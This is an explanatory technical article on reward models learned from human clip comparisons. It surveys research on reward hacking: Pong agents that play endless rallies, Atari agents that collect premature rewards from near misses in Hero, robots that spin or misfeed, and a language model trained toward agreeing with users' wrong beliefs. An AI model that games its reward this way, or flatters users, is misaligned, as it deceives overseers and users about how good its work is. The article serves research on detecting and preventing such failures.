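# Reward hacking in reward models learned from human comparisons, and the limits of judging short clips

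## How a reward is learned from comparisons of clips

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, such as the points just scored in a video game or the distance a simulated robot has just covered. Somebody has to write the rule that produces this number, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can tell whether a robot is doing either job well, but few could write a formula that measures this from the robot's sensor readings. A formula that is only roughly right often leads to behaviour nobody wanted.

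Learning from comparisons needs no reward formula. A person watches two short recordings of the agent and picks the better one. From hundreds or thousands of these choices, a neural network learns to predict which recording a person would pick, and the scores it uses to make those predictions serve as the reward. Others had tried the idea on small problems before Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made it work in 2017 with large neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots.

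An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions or, for a language model, its way of producing responses. An *episode* is one complete run of the task. A *clip*, also called a "segment" or "fragment", is a short stretch of an episode that a rater watches. The *reward model* is the network that learns from the comparisons to give behaviour a numerical score. The *true reward* measures what people want from the agent. In game experiments it is usually the game's own score, which the researchers hide from the agent and use to check the result. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score from the reward model through behaviour that does badly on the true reward.

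### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model side by side. In their Atari experiments the work went in this order:

1. The policy plays the game, and the software records the play.
2. The software draws pairs of clips from the recordings.
3. A rater watches each pair and picks the clip in which better things happen.
4. The software refits the reward model to the choices collected so far.
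5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns higher scores from the reward model.

The changed policy then plays differently, which produces new clips. These steps run at the same time, so the policy's training does not pause for the rater.

The policy plays randomly at first. Before it began to learn, the team collected 500 comparisons of this random play and trained the reward model on them, because a policy that follows an untrained reward model may settle permanently into bad play. The rate of new comparisons then fell to about half its initial level after 5 million frames of training, and to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule was a compromise between having a usable reward model early and correcting it later, when the policy reached situations that random play never had. The reward model also trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so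 that old clips of clumsy play would not outweigh recent ones.

The team fitted three reward models, each to a different random sample of the raters' answers, and averaged their scores. The software considered about ten pairs for every one it sent to a rater, and chose those on which the three models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

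The rater could also declare a tie or answer "can't tell". The software stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "can't tell" answers.

This method can work with little human feedback. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share of behaviour that a person reviews at around 0.1%. The reward model scores the rest, so the result depends on how well it generalises beyond the clips that people judged.

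The training loop has changed little since then. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm using a model that processes images and text in place of the human rater, but it still alternates between training the reward model and training the policy.

### From choices to scores

The reward model gives a score to each step of play, whereas the rater judges a whole clip. To connect the two, the method adds up the scores inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of the rewards inside one clip its *partial return*. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums that the reward model gives to the two clips. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first is

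$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to infer the strength of competitors from the results of their contests. Here the clips are the competitors, and the rater's choice is the result. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

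Suppose the scores in the first clip sum to 2 and those in the second sum to 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that a rater would choose the first clip about 73 times in 100.

Raters also make mistakes, even when the better clip is obvious. The plain formula gives such mistakes very little chance, because its probability for the better clip approaches 1 as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71, and it can't exceed 0.95 however large the gap is.

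Fitting the reward model means choosing its scores so that the predictions agree with the recorded answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big( \mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \big)$$

The sum runs over all stored comparisons. The weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the rater chose the second, and one half each for a tie. In the example, with the plain formula and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first clip and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Less expected answers produce a larger loss, so they change the scores more. Assuming that 10% of answers are random limits the loss from a single answer to about 3, however strongly the model predicted the opposite answer, whereas the loss under the plain formula could grow without limit.

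A rater's answer does not show which moment in the clip decided it. Because the formula uses only the sum of the step scores, one comparison raises the score of every step in the chosen clip by the same amount, including steps in which nothing happened. Working out which steps deserved the increase is a problem of *credit assignment*. The reward model can solve it only over many comparisons, as the steps that matter keep appearing in the clips that raters choose.

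The formula also depends only on the difference between the sums. Adding a constant to the score of every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predictions don't change and the comparisons can't determine the constant. This does no harm if all episodes have the same length, since every episode's total shifts equally. Knox and colleagues show that it can matter when episode lengths vary, using a small grid in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If every reward is raised by two, each step earns a point instead. The predictions for any pair of equally long clips stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever.

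Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because the agent can learn something about the task from when an episode ends, even if no rater provided that information. The open-source library `imitation`, which includes a version of their method, raises an error by default if episodes differ in length.

### Synthetic labels

Many experiments replace the rater with a program that reads the true reward, and its answers are called *synthetic labels*. In the 2017 version, the program picked the clip with more true reward and declared a tie if the two were equal. The version in the imitation library adds Bradley-Terry noise by default, so it usually picks the better clip but sometimes picks the worse one.

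Synthetic labels are cheap, and they make failures easier to diagnose. If a policy goes wrong even though a program labeled every comparison correctly, careless or confused raters cannot be the cause. But the program adds up only the reward inside the two clips, so its labels are based on no more of the episode than a person's are.

### Three lengths of time

The Atari set-up involves three different lengths of time, at 15 steps per second, so short clips do not mean that the agent itself is short-sighted.

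| Stretch of play | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Input from which the reward model computes one score | 4 | about 0.3 |
| Clip that the rater watches | 25 | 1.7 |
| Future that counts in training the policy | roughly 100 | about 7 |

The rater watches a clip of 25 steps, while the reward model takes a stack of four successive frames as input, which is enough to tell which way a ball is moving.

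The third figure comes from the *discount factor*, a number just below 1 by which the training algorithm multiplies a future reward once for every step of delay. Christiano and colleagues used a factor of 0.99, so a reward 25 steps away keeps 78% of its value, one 100 steps away keeps 37%, and one half a minute away keeps about 1%. This decline has no sharp cutoff, but a common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 steps. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) applies this rule to the same discount factor.

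Researchers can change each of these lengths independently. A higher discount factor makes the policy pursue more distant rewards, but it doesn't give the rater any more information. Longer clips give the rater more context, but the reward model can still only represent the rater's judgment as a sum of scores, each based on a quarter-second of footage. If the rater liked a manoeuvre that takes a full second to recognise, a reward model with four frames of input may be unable to represent what was good about it.

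### Why short clips can be enough

A policy can learn to play well for minutes from raters who never watched more than two seconds at a time, because many goals are sums of short events. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the score is the total for all the bricks broken. A rater comparing two clips only needs to notice that a brick broke in one and not in the other. Suppose the reward model learns from such choices to give 1 for a broken brick and 0 for everything else. The rewards then add up to 30 for an episode with 30 broken bricks and 10 for an episode with 10, so the reward model ranks the two episodes correctly even though no rater compared them.

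The rater also doesn't have to understand what made the brick break, and the paddle stroke that sent the ball toward it may not be in the clip. The rater judges how good the events in the clip are. The reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which actions lead to those events, because it trains on whole stretches of play and can assign credit to earlier actions over a horizon of about 100 steps.

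Mathematical work supports the argument under certain conditions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in an idealised setting, comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every step that can occur in the task. Comparisons of complete episodes are less informative in this setting because they leave several reward functions possible. This ambiguity does not matter for training in the same task if the rater can observe everything, because the comparisons still settle which policy is best, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains.

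The proof assumes unlimited data and raters whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The frequency of these errors shows how much two clips differ in reward. If raters choose one clip over another 73% of the time, the formula implies a difference of 1; if they choose it 95% of the time, the difference is about 3. Raters who never err reveal which clip is better but not by how much. The proof also allows fragments of every length, down to a single step, and Skalse and colleagues leave open what follows if there is a minimum or maximum length. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee success for 25-step clips with error-free synthetic labels. Such clips still sometimes worked very well in practice. With 3,300 synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues matched or came close to the results of training on the true reward in Pong and the shooting game BeamRider.

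The argument holds only if the goal can be split into rewards for single moments, each visible when it occurs, and raters judge a clip by what happens in it. The reward model's scores must also stay accurate in every state the policy reaches, because the algorithm that adds up the scores includes their errors in the total.

### Two faults

That last requirement fails when the compared clips lack *coverage* of the situations and behaviour that the trained policy will reach. The reward model then has to extrapolate. An estimate that is too low does limited damage because the policy avoids that behaviour, but one that is too high leads training to produce more and more of it. Leike and colleagues observed this when human feedback stopped early in training; in Pong, the resulting policy kept the ball in play without trying to win. This can happen even if every clip is long enough and every answer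 is correct. The remedy is to compare clips of the policy's current behaviour.

The other fault is using clips that are too short to show whether the behavior serves the goal. Suppose a robot should clean every room of a house once. A two-second clip of it cleaning the kitchen looks the same on the first visit as on the fifth, so a rater has no reason to prefer either, and the reward model learns to reward kitchen cleaning on every visit. Comparing more clips of the same length from the current policy does not help, because none of them shows whether the kitchen has already been cleaned. The rater needs to know what happened before or after the clip, from longer footage or another source, and the reward model needs an input that can include the same information.

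## Endless rallies in Pong: comparisons collected only at the start of training

Pong is a video version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores a point when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first to 21 points wins. The true reward for a whole game is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to +21, according to *Driving Reinforcement Learning with Models* (2019). When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some of their agents ended up playing endless rallies, an early example of poor coverage.

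### The experiment

The experiment was an ablation, a test in which researchers change one part of a method to find out how much it contributes. In this one, the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training instead of throughout it, so the policy trained on a frozen reward model, one that receives no new comparisons.

Each Atari agent had about 5,000 synthetic labels, compared with 5,500 in the normal version, and the reported curves average three runs. The results were poor. In Pong, training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any. It played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events over and over. Because the labels were synthetic, careless raters did not cause this behavior.

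The same change also led to poor results on the simulated robots, where the curves average five runs with 700 synthetic labels each. Normally 175 of the 700 labels came from an untrained policy and the rest from later in training, and the robots then did nearly as well as when trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. Christiano and colleagues describe the odd behaviour only for Pong, but the robot result suggests that the problem is not limited to games where points are rare. A robot's true reward depends on quantities that change at every step, such as its position and speed, so even a clip of clumsy movement contains some information about it. Early clips probably still give little information about how fast, steady running should score, because an untrained robot never runs.

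### How the rally arises

Christiano and colleagues blame a shift in the situations the agent visits as its policy improves. A reward model trained only on early play captures just part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises this part can behave strangely.

Early in training, a Pong agent loses almost every point. A random player averages a score of −20.7 per game, according to the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). A game ends at 21 points, so if the random player loses every game, it wins about 0.3 points per game, or one for every 70 it loses. It seldom scores because the built-in opponent follows the ball, as *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) notes.

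The endless rally can then develop as follows:

1. The agent plays randomly and loses point after point. The labelling program prefers clips without a lost point, so the reward model learns to give a low score when the ball passes the agent's paddle.
2. The policy trains on these scores and learns to return the ball. This is real progress, since the true reward rises from about −21 towards 0.
3. Rallies get longer, and the agent reaches situations that random play rarely produced, including some in which the opponent could miss.
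4. The program compares no clips of these new situations. The reward model still gives them scores, but it extrapolates those scores from clips of bad play. If the score for a won point is too low, the policy has no reason to learn how to win one.

An agent can learn to return the ball reliably without learning how to win. *Driving Reinforcement Learning with Models* combined a learning agent with a controller that improved the agent's defence, but too much influence from the controller could weaken the agent's attack. The opponent's simple behaviour may also explain why the rallies repeated exactly. If the agent and the opponent each make the same return every time, the ball keeps following the same path.

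Comparisons collected throughout training supply the missing information. An agent that can keep up a rally will occasionally win a point by luck. When the program compares a clip of this with a clip of ordinary rallying, it ranks the winning clip higher. The reward model then raises its score for winning, and the policy starts to learn shots that win points.

### A toy calculation

The true reward is −1 for a lost point and +1 for a won one. Suppose a reward model instead gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, including a won point.

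| How the agent plays | Learned score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 0–21 | −21 | −21 |
| Rallies endlessly | 0 | 0 |
| Wins 21–10 | −10 | +11 |
| Wins 21–0 | 0 | +21 |

The learned score is the same for an endless rally and a perfect win. It is lower for a 21–10 win, because it penalises the ten lost points and gives no credit for the 21 won. If the agent can't attack without losing an occasional point, training on this score will favour rallying.

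The reward model's only error in this example is an underestimate. Such errors often do limited damage, but here the model undervalues the whole aim of the game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a reward model should be accurate even in states the agent has never visited, partly so that the agent explores valuable behaviour it has not yet tried.

On the early comparisons, this faulty reward model would look almost perfect. Suppose that half the clips of random play show a point being scored. If the agent wins one point for every 70 it loses, about 0.7% of clips show a won point. The reward model is wrong only when it compares one of these with a clip in which nobody scores, because it predicts a tie. That happens in about 7 comparisons out of 1,000, or 35 out of 5,000.

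Leike and colleagues describe a different error in their own account of the Pong agent, in which the reward model scored hitting the ball back and forth above either winning or losing a point. If, for example, the reward model also gives 0.01 for every step while the ball is in play, a 25-step clip gains only 0.25, but a minute of rallying lasts 900 steps and earns 9. Winning a point then forfeits a little of this reward, because play stops until the next serve. Either error can produce an endless rally, so the one the reward model had learned cannot be identified from the behaviour alone.

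### Why clip length was not the cause

The endless rallies came from collecting comparisons only at the start of training, although the short clips might seem to be the cause. In a 1.7-second clip, an endless rally looks like competent play, and a viewer would have to watch for much longer to notice that nobody ever scores.

However, the ablation changed the timing of the program's comparisons but not the length of the clips. When comparisons continued throughout training, 3,300 synthetic labels on clips of the same length were enough for Pong, fewer than the 5,000 that failed here. So neither clip length nor a shortage of labels caused the failure. The labelling program, like the human raters in the main experiments, only had to prefer a clip in which the opponent missed the ball, and 1.7 seconds is easily long enough to show a miss. It did not need to recognise that a rally was endless.

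Poor coverage can also cause failures when the comparisons involve complete episodes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each. They recorded the episodes by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy's actions, and they gave the reward models all the information needed to determine the true reward. They then tested each reward model on unseen comparisons and trained a policy on its scores.

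| Task | Correct on unseen comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recorded feeding episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from in front. The reward model learned to reward movement towards the head and beyond it, when it should have rewarded a small distance between spoon and mouth. Both rules reward the same movements while the spoon is in front of the face. Training then produced a robot that moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. Watching each episode in full did not prevent this, because few if any showed a spoon behind a head. In all three tasks, the reward model gave the failed policy a higher score than the successful one, so the fault lay in the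 learned reward, not the reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Why low error on the data is not enough

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a general result about this kind of failure. They consider a language model that answers prompts and a reward model that scores the answers, with learned and true rewards both between 0 and 1. Let $J_{\text{learned}}(\pi)$ be the average learned reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its average true reward. Both may include the same penalty for departing from an earlier policy, since it cancels in the difference. Then

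$$|J_{\text{learned}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi)| \le C(\pi)\sqrt{L}$$

Here $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of prompts and answers used to train it. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures how far the policy has moved from them:

$$C(\pi) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\pi}}{p_{\text{data}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

The ratio compares how often a prompt and answer occur under the policy, $p_{\pi}$, with how often they occur in the data, $p_{\text{data}}$. If the two distributions are identical, $C(\pi)$ is 1. The theorem limits the gap only if the data distribution gives some probability to everything the policy does and $C(\pi)$ is finite.

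Suppose one type of answer makes up 0.1% of the data but half of what the trained policy produces. The coverage coefficient is then about 15.8, so even if the square root of $L$ is only 0.03, the gap between the learned and true averages can be as large as 0.47. The gap is that large if the reward model overrates this type of answer by 0.95 and is accurate on everything else. The same inequality applies to Pong if we replace prompts and answers with situations and actions, and average over steps of play.

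Another difficulty is that, in practice, $L$ usually cannot be measured from comparisons. They show which of two answers a rater prefers, but $L$ depends on the true reward of each answer, which is unknown.

A large gap between the two averages does not by itself show how much better the policy could have been. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, address this by comparing the policy trained on the learned reward, $\pi_{\text{learned}}$, with the policy that the same training would produce from the true reward, $\pi_{\text{true}}$:

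$$J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_{\text{learned}}) \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,C_{\max}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})$$

In this formula, $J$ is the average true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. The variance measures how much the reward model's error varies across the labelled outputs. If the error is the same on every output, the variance is zero and the error does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of the outputs unchanged.

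Training on different mixtures of the learned and true rewards can produce different policies. The coverage factor $C_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which any of these policies makes an output more common than it is among the labelled outputs. The theorem assumes that the labelled outputs come from a distribution that includes everything the starting model can produce, and that training finds the exact optimum. With $\beta$ at 1 and a variance of 0.01, a coverage factor of 2 limits the loss to 0.01, while a factor of 1,000 limits it only to 5.

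These are upper limits, so poor coverage does not guarantee failure. A simplified case in the same paper shows how failure can happen. A model gives either a good output with true reward 0 or a bad one with true reward −1, and an automatic judge mistakenly scores good outputs 0 and bad ones 1. If 1% of the model's outputs are bad before training, the judge's mean squared error on them all is only 0.04. But training against this judge raises the share of bad outputs to 60% when $\beta$ is 5, and to more than 99% when $\beta$ is 10.

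Dandapanthula and colleagues found a similar effect with a real language model, which answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising the model against it raised the rate of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 true labels on the model's ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels were for correct answers. The researchers then chose another 256 answers to label, using a rule that gives extra weight to outputs that might become more likely after optimisation. Half of these answers were wrong, and the error rate dropped to 2.1%. The researchers calculated the optimised model exactly, so imperfect training can't explain the difference.

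They also trained a model in the ordinary way to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The original judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Another language model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight came from the untrained model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When the researchers chose the eight using their rule, the share fell to 1.0%. A language model supplied the reference labels in place of doctors, but the result again depended on which outputs received labels.

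### What regularisation can repair

Another response to poor coverage is to keep the policy close to behaviour that the data cover. Regularisation here means subtracting a penalty from the learned score as the policy moves away from a reference policy. For language models, the penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

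This reduces the risk but does not remove it. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can work if the data cover every policy within a given KL distance of the reference. Without that coverage, a small KL divergence is not enough, because it is an average and can stay small even when one rare response becomes far more likely. For example, a policy can stay within a KL divergence of 1 while giving, 10% of the time, a response that the reference policy gives about once in 220,000. A reward model trained on the reference policy's responses may have had no examples of that response.

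The distribution of errors in the learned reward also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that relaxing a KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily good results if the errors are light-tailed, meaning very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that large ones are more common, some policies can gain an arbitrarily high learned reward while doing no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

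What the penalty compares also matters for an agent that acts over many steps. A slightly different paddle movement at each step can turn a quick loss into a long rally, so two policies with similar actions can visit very different situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), therefore penalise a policy for differing from the reference policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. They prove that this can guarantee an improvement in true reward over the reference policy, provided that the learned and true rewards are correlated under the reference policy. It also improved the true reward in every environment they tested.

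The guarantee concerns improvement over the reference policy, which may be a low standard. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates their definition of reward hacking: a policy trained on the correlated reward does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is random play in Pong, the endless rally is not reward hacking by this definition, because it scores 0 and random play averages −20.7. The correlation condition does not reveal the problem either, because the learned and true rewards in the toy example have a correlation of about 0.99 over random play, where almost every point is lost.

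A penalty strong enough to keep the agent near random play would prevent both endless rallies and winning, because the early data cover neither. A weaker penalty would let the agent learn to return the ball, but the reward model would still not reward it for scoring. Correcting that requires comparisons that include won points.

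## Frozen reward models in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye

The Pong agents that ended up in endless rallies had reward models trained only on early, clumsy play. A reward model that has already guided one agent to a high score has been trained on much better data, but a second agent can still fail to learn the game from it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine Atari games. In three of them, the second agent learned to earn a high score from the reward model while its game score collapsed.

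### The experiment

Six of the games (BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest) came from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are very hard to learn by trial and error alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent that learned only from comparisons made no progress, so the team also gave its agents recordings of an expert game tester to imitate.

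Training then ran in 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played for 100,000 steps (nearly two hours) while the reward model stayed fixed. The reward model then trained on all the comparisons collected so far, including new ones of random 1.7-second clips from that round. A full run took 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons, including 500 collected before the first round. Most runs used synthetic labels. Some also used 1,000 automatic comparisons, each ranking a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent's initial play.

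With these automatic comparisons, the agents reached the following average game scores in the three added games:

| Game | Expert's recordings | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained with online comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |

To test frozen reward models, the researchers took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with online comparisons, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the reward model's score kept rising during training while the game score plummeted. The published curves show only one run for each of the three, so we know this collapse can happen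 but not how often it would.

### Rewards that came too early

In Hero, the player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explains that the agent stood close to a spider, started shooting and then turned around, so the shot went the other way. The reward model gave this a high score, as if the shot were about to hit. Because the spider survived, the agent could repeat this indefinitely, whereas it could kill the spider only once.

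*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose, describes similar exploits in the other two games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model gave the reward for taking a key too early, in response to a movement that only looked like grabbing it. In Private Eye, it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect but did not.

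Ibarz and colleagues connect these exploits to imprecise timing. The learned scores matched the game's points less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, so a reward could arrive slightly too soon. The comparisons do little to correct the timing because they concern only the total score in each clip. Suppose the game awards points when a shot hits, but the reward model gives its score three steps earlier, while the shot is on its way. Of the 28 possible 25-step clips that include at least one of these moments, 22 include both, so their totals are the same as if the score had come on time. The early score changes the total only in the other six clips, which start or end between the two moments.

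While every shot hits, an early reward does little harm, since the agent still has to shoot spiders to get it. The mistake matters once the agent can get the reward without killing the spider. Comparing a clip of a near miss with a clip in which nothing happens would then expose the mistake, because the program would label the pair a tie while the reward model would predict a clear preference. The reward model was trained on too few comparisons of near misses. The clips were long enough, since 1.7 seconds is enough to show that the spider survived, and shorter clips would, if anything, locate the reward more precisely.

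### Why a second agent fails where the first succeeded

The comparisons in a successful run show one agent's play as it learns, from clumsy early attempts through later mistakes to skilled play. If this agent found a loophole in the reward model, later comparisons could close it. Loopholes it never reached stayed open, and a new agent that makes different random choices can reach them. The comparisons include examples of success, which were too rare in the early comparisons in Pong, but too few examples of failures that resemble success.

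The new agent also had much longer to exploit each mistake, because it trained on a single version of the reward model for up to 50 million steps. The first agent trained on each version for 100,000 steps before the next update. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters more. Continuing to train the first agent on its own frozen reward model would help to separate their effects.

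Scarce rewards probably made the problem worse. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a large share of the clip pairs contained no points, so the program labeled them ties, which gave the reward model little information about what earns points. Even the full 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps of play, less than 1% of the agent's experience.

### Relearning on a simulated robot and in small grids

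The half-page Atari test did not examine what makes the failure more or less likely. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied that question in simpler tasks. It calls the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler*, and the new agent that later trains on the frozen reward model the *relearner*. A relearning failure occurs when the relearner earns little true reward.

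Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot should run fast without using too much force. Every reward model learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five relearners on each model.

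Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. With 8 million steps, the sampler ran well for most of the rounds, so most clips showed behaviour with high true reward. With 1 million steps, the clips were spread more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model trained on the concentrated data learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learned little about the transition from bad to good. A relearner starts with random movements, so it needs reliable scores for that transition.

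Unlike the near misses in Hero, this failure doesn't require the relearner to find a loophole. The relearner may just get poor guidance at the start. A skilled sampler can also be a poor source of comparisons if it improves too quickly. However, the effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid world, where training the sampler for longer did not noticeably harm the relearners. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their true rewards are simple and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

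A second experiment produced behaviour closer to the Atari exploits. A wall with a narrow gap divided a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the true reward favoured staying inside. The sampler mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and a neural network trained on them could give some outside cells a high score by accident. When such a score exceeded every score inside, the best policy under the learned reward was to go to that outside cell. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, and some of those earned almost no true reward.

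Averaging the scores of five reward models removed these failures. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers performed about the same as before. The five networks give similar scores where they have data, but their accidental high scores tend to fall in different places. If their errors in a cell were independent and equally large on average, averaging would reduce the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single network's. Averaging reduces the error less if the networks make the same mistake, as they may when they all learn from the same misleading data.

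Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models, but Ibarz and colleagues used only one, because choosing clips by the models' disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random and slowed down training. Averaging several models might have made some of the Atari loopholes less rewarding. It would probably have helped less with rewards that come too early, since all the models would have learned from clips in which the shot and the hit occur together.

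McKinney and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely test whether a learned reward can train a new agent. If only the sampler performs well, they argue, the method has learned a policy and used the reward model as an aid. That may be enough for someone who needs one agent for one environment, but not for someone who wants to reuse the reward model with a larger network or a better training algorithm. McKinney and colleagues also note that language models can exploit learned rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* reaches a similar view from theory, showing that a substitute for the true reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. It suggests treating learned rewards as aids to policy learning instead of specifications.

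### Causal confusion

A reward model gives a near miss a high score if it has learned to recognise something that usually accompanies success, such as a shot close to a spider, instead of success itself. Researchers call this error *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning. The paper also describes a related error in the game CoinRun, where an agent should collect a coin that always lies to the right. Because running to the right and getting the coin earn the same reward, an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

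Tien and colleagues, whose feeding robot moved its spoon behind the patient's head, examined where such errors come from. In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm should move its tip to a target. The policy trained on the learned reward instead folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. Joint speed correlated slightly with true reward in the data, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. This bonus had little effect on the recorded movements, but it grows with speed, and a spinning arm moves far faster than the arm did in the data. The spinning policy averaged 45.0 on the learned reward and −42.7 on the true reward, while a policy trained on the true reward averaged 3.4 and −5.6.

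When the researchers removed joint speeds and other irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input, the Reacher policy improved greatly. This remedy requires knowing in advance which measurements are irrelevant. It didn't help the feeding robot, where the misleading measurement is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

Leaving out a relevant measurement also caused failures. In a version of the feeding task where the reward model could observe everything relevant, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Without information about the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited observations, so the missing information harmed the reward model, not the robot's ability to do the task.

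A simulated rater whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. Reward models trained on its labels led to far worse policies than those trained on error-free labels, even though they predicted unseen comparisons at least as well.

Tien and colleagues also tried regularisation, with a penalty for entering unfamiliar situations. They estimated unfamiliarity with a second network, trained beforehand to tell recorded behaviour from the policy's own. The penalty made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit errors in that network as well.

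### How far online comparisons prevent hacking

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. They take this as evidence that online comparisons effectively prevent it in Atari. During online training, they also saw the game score temporarily fall while the learned score rose. This was more common when labels contained errors.

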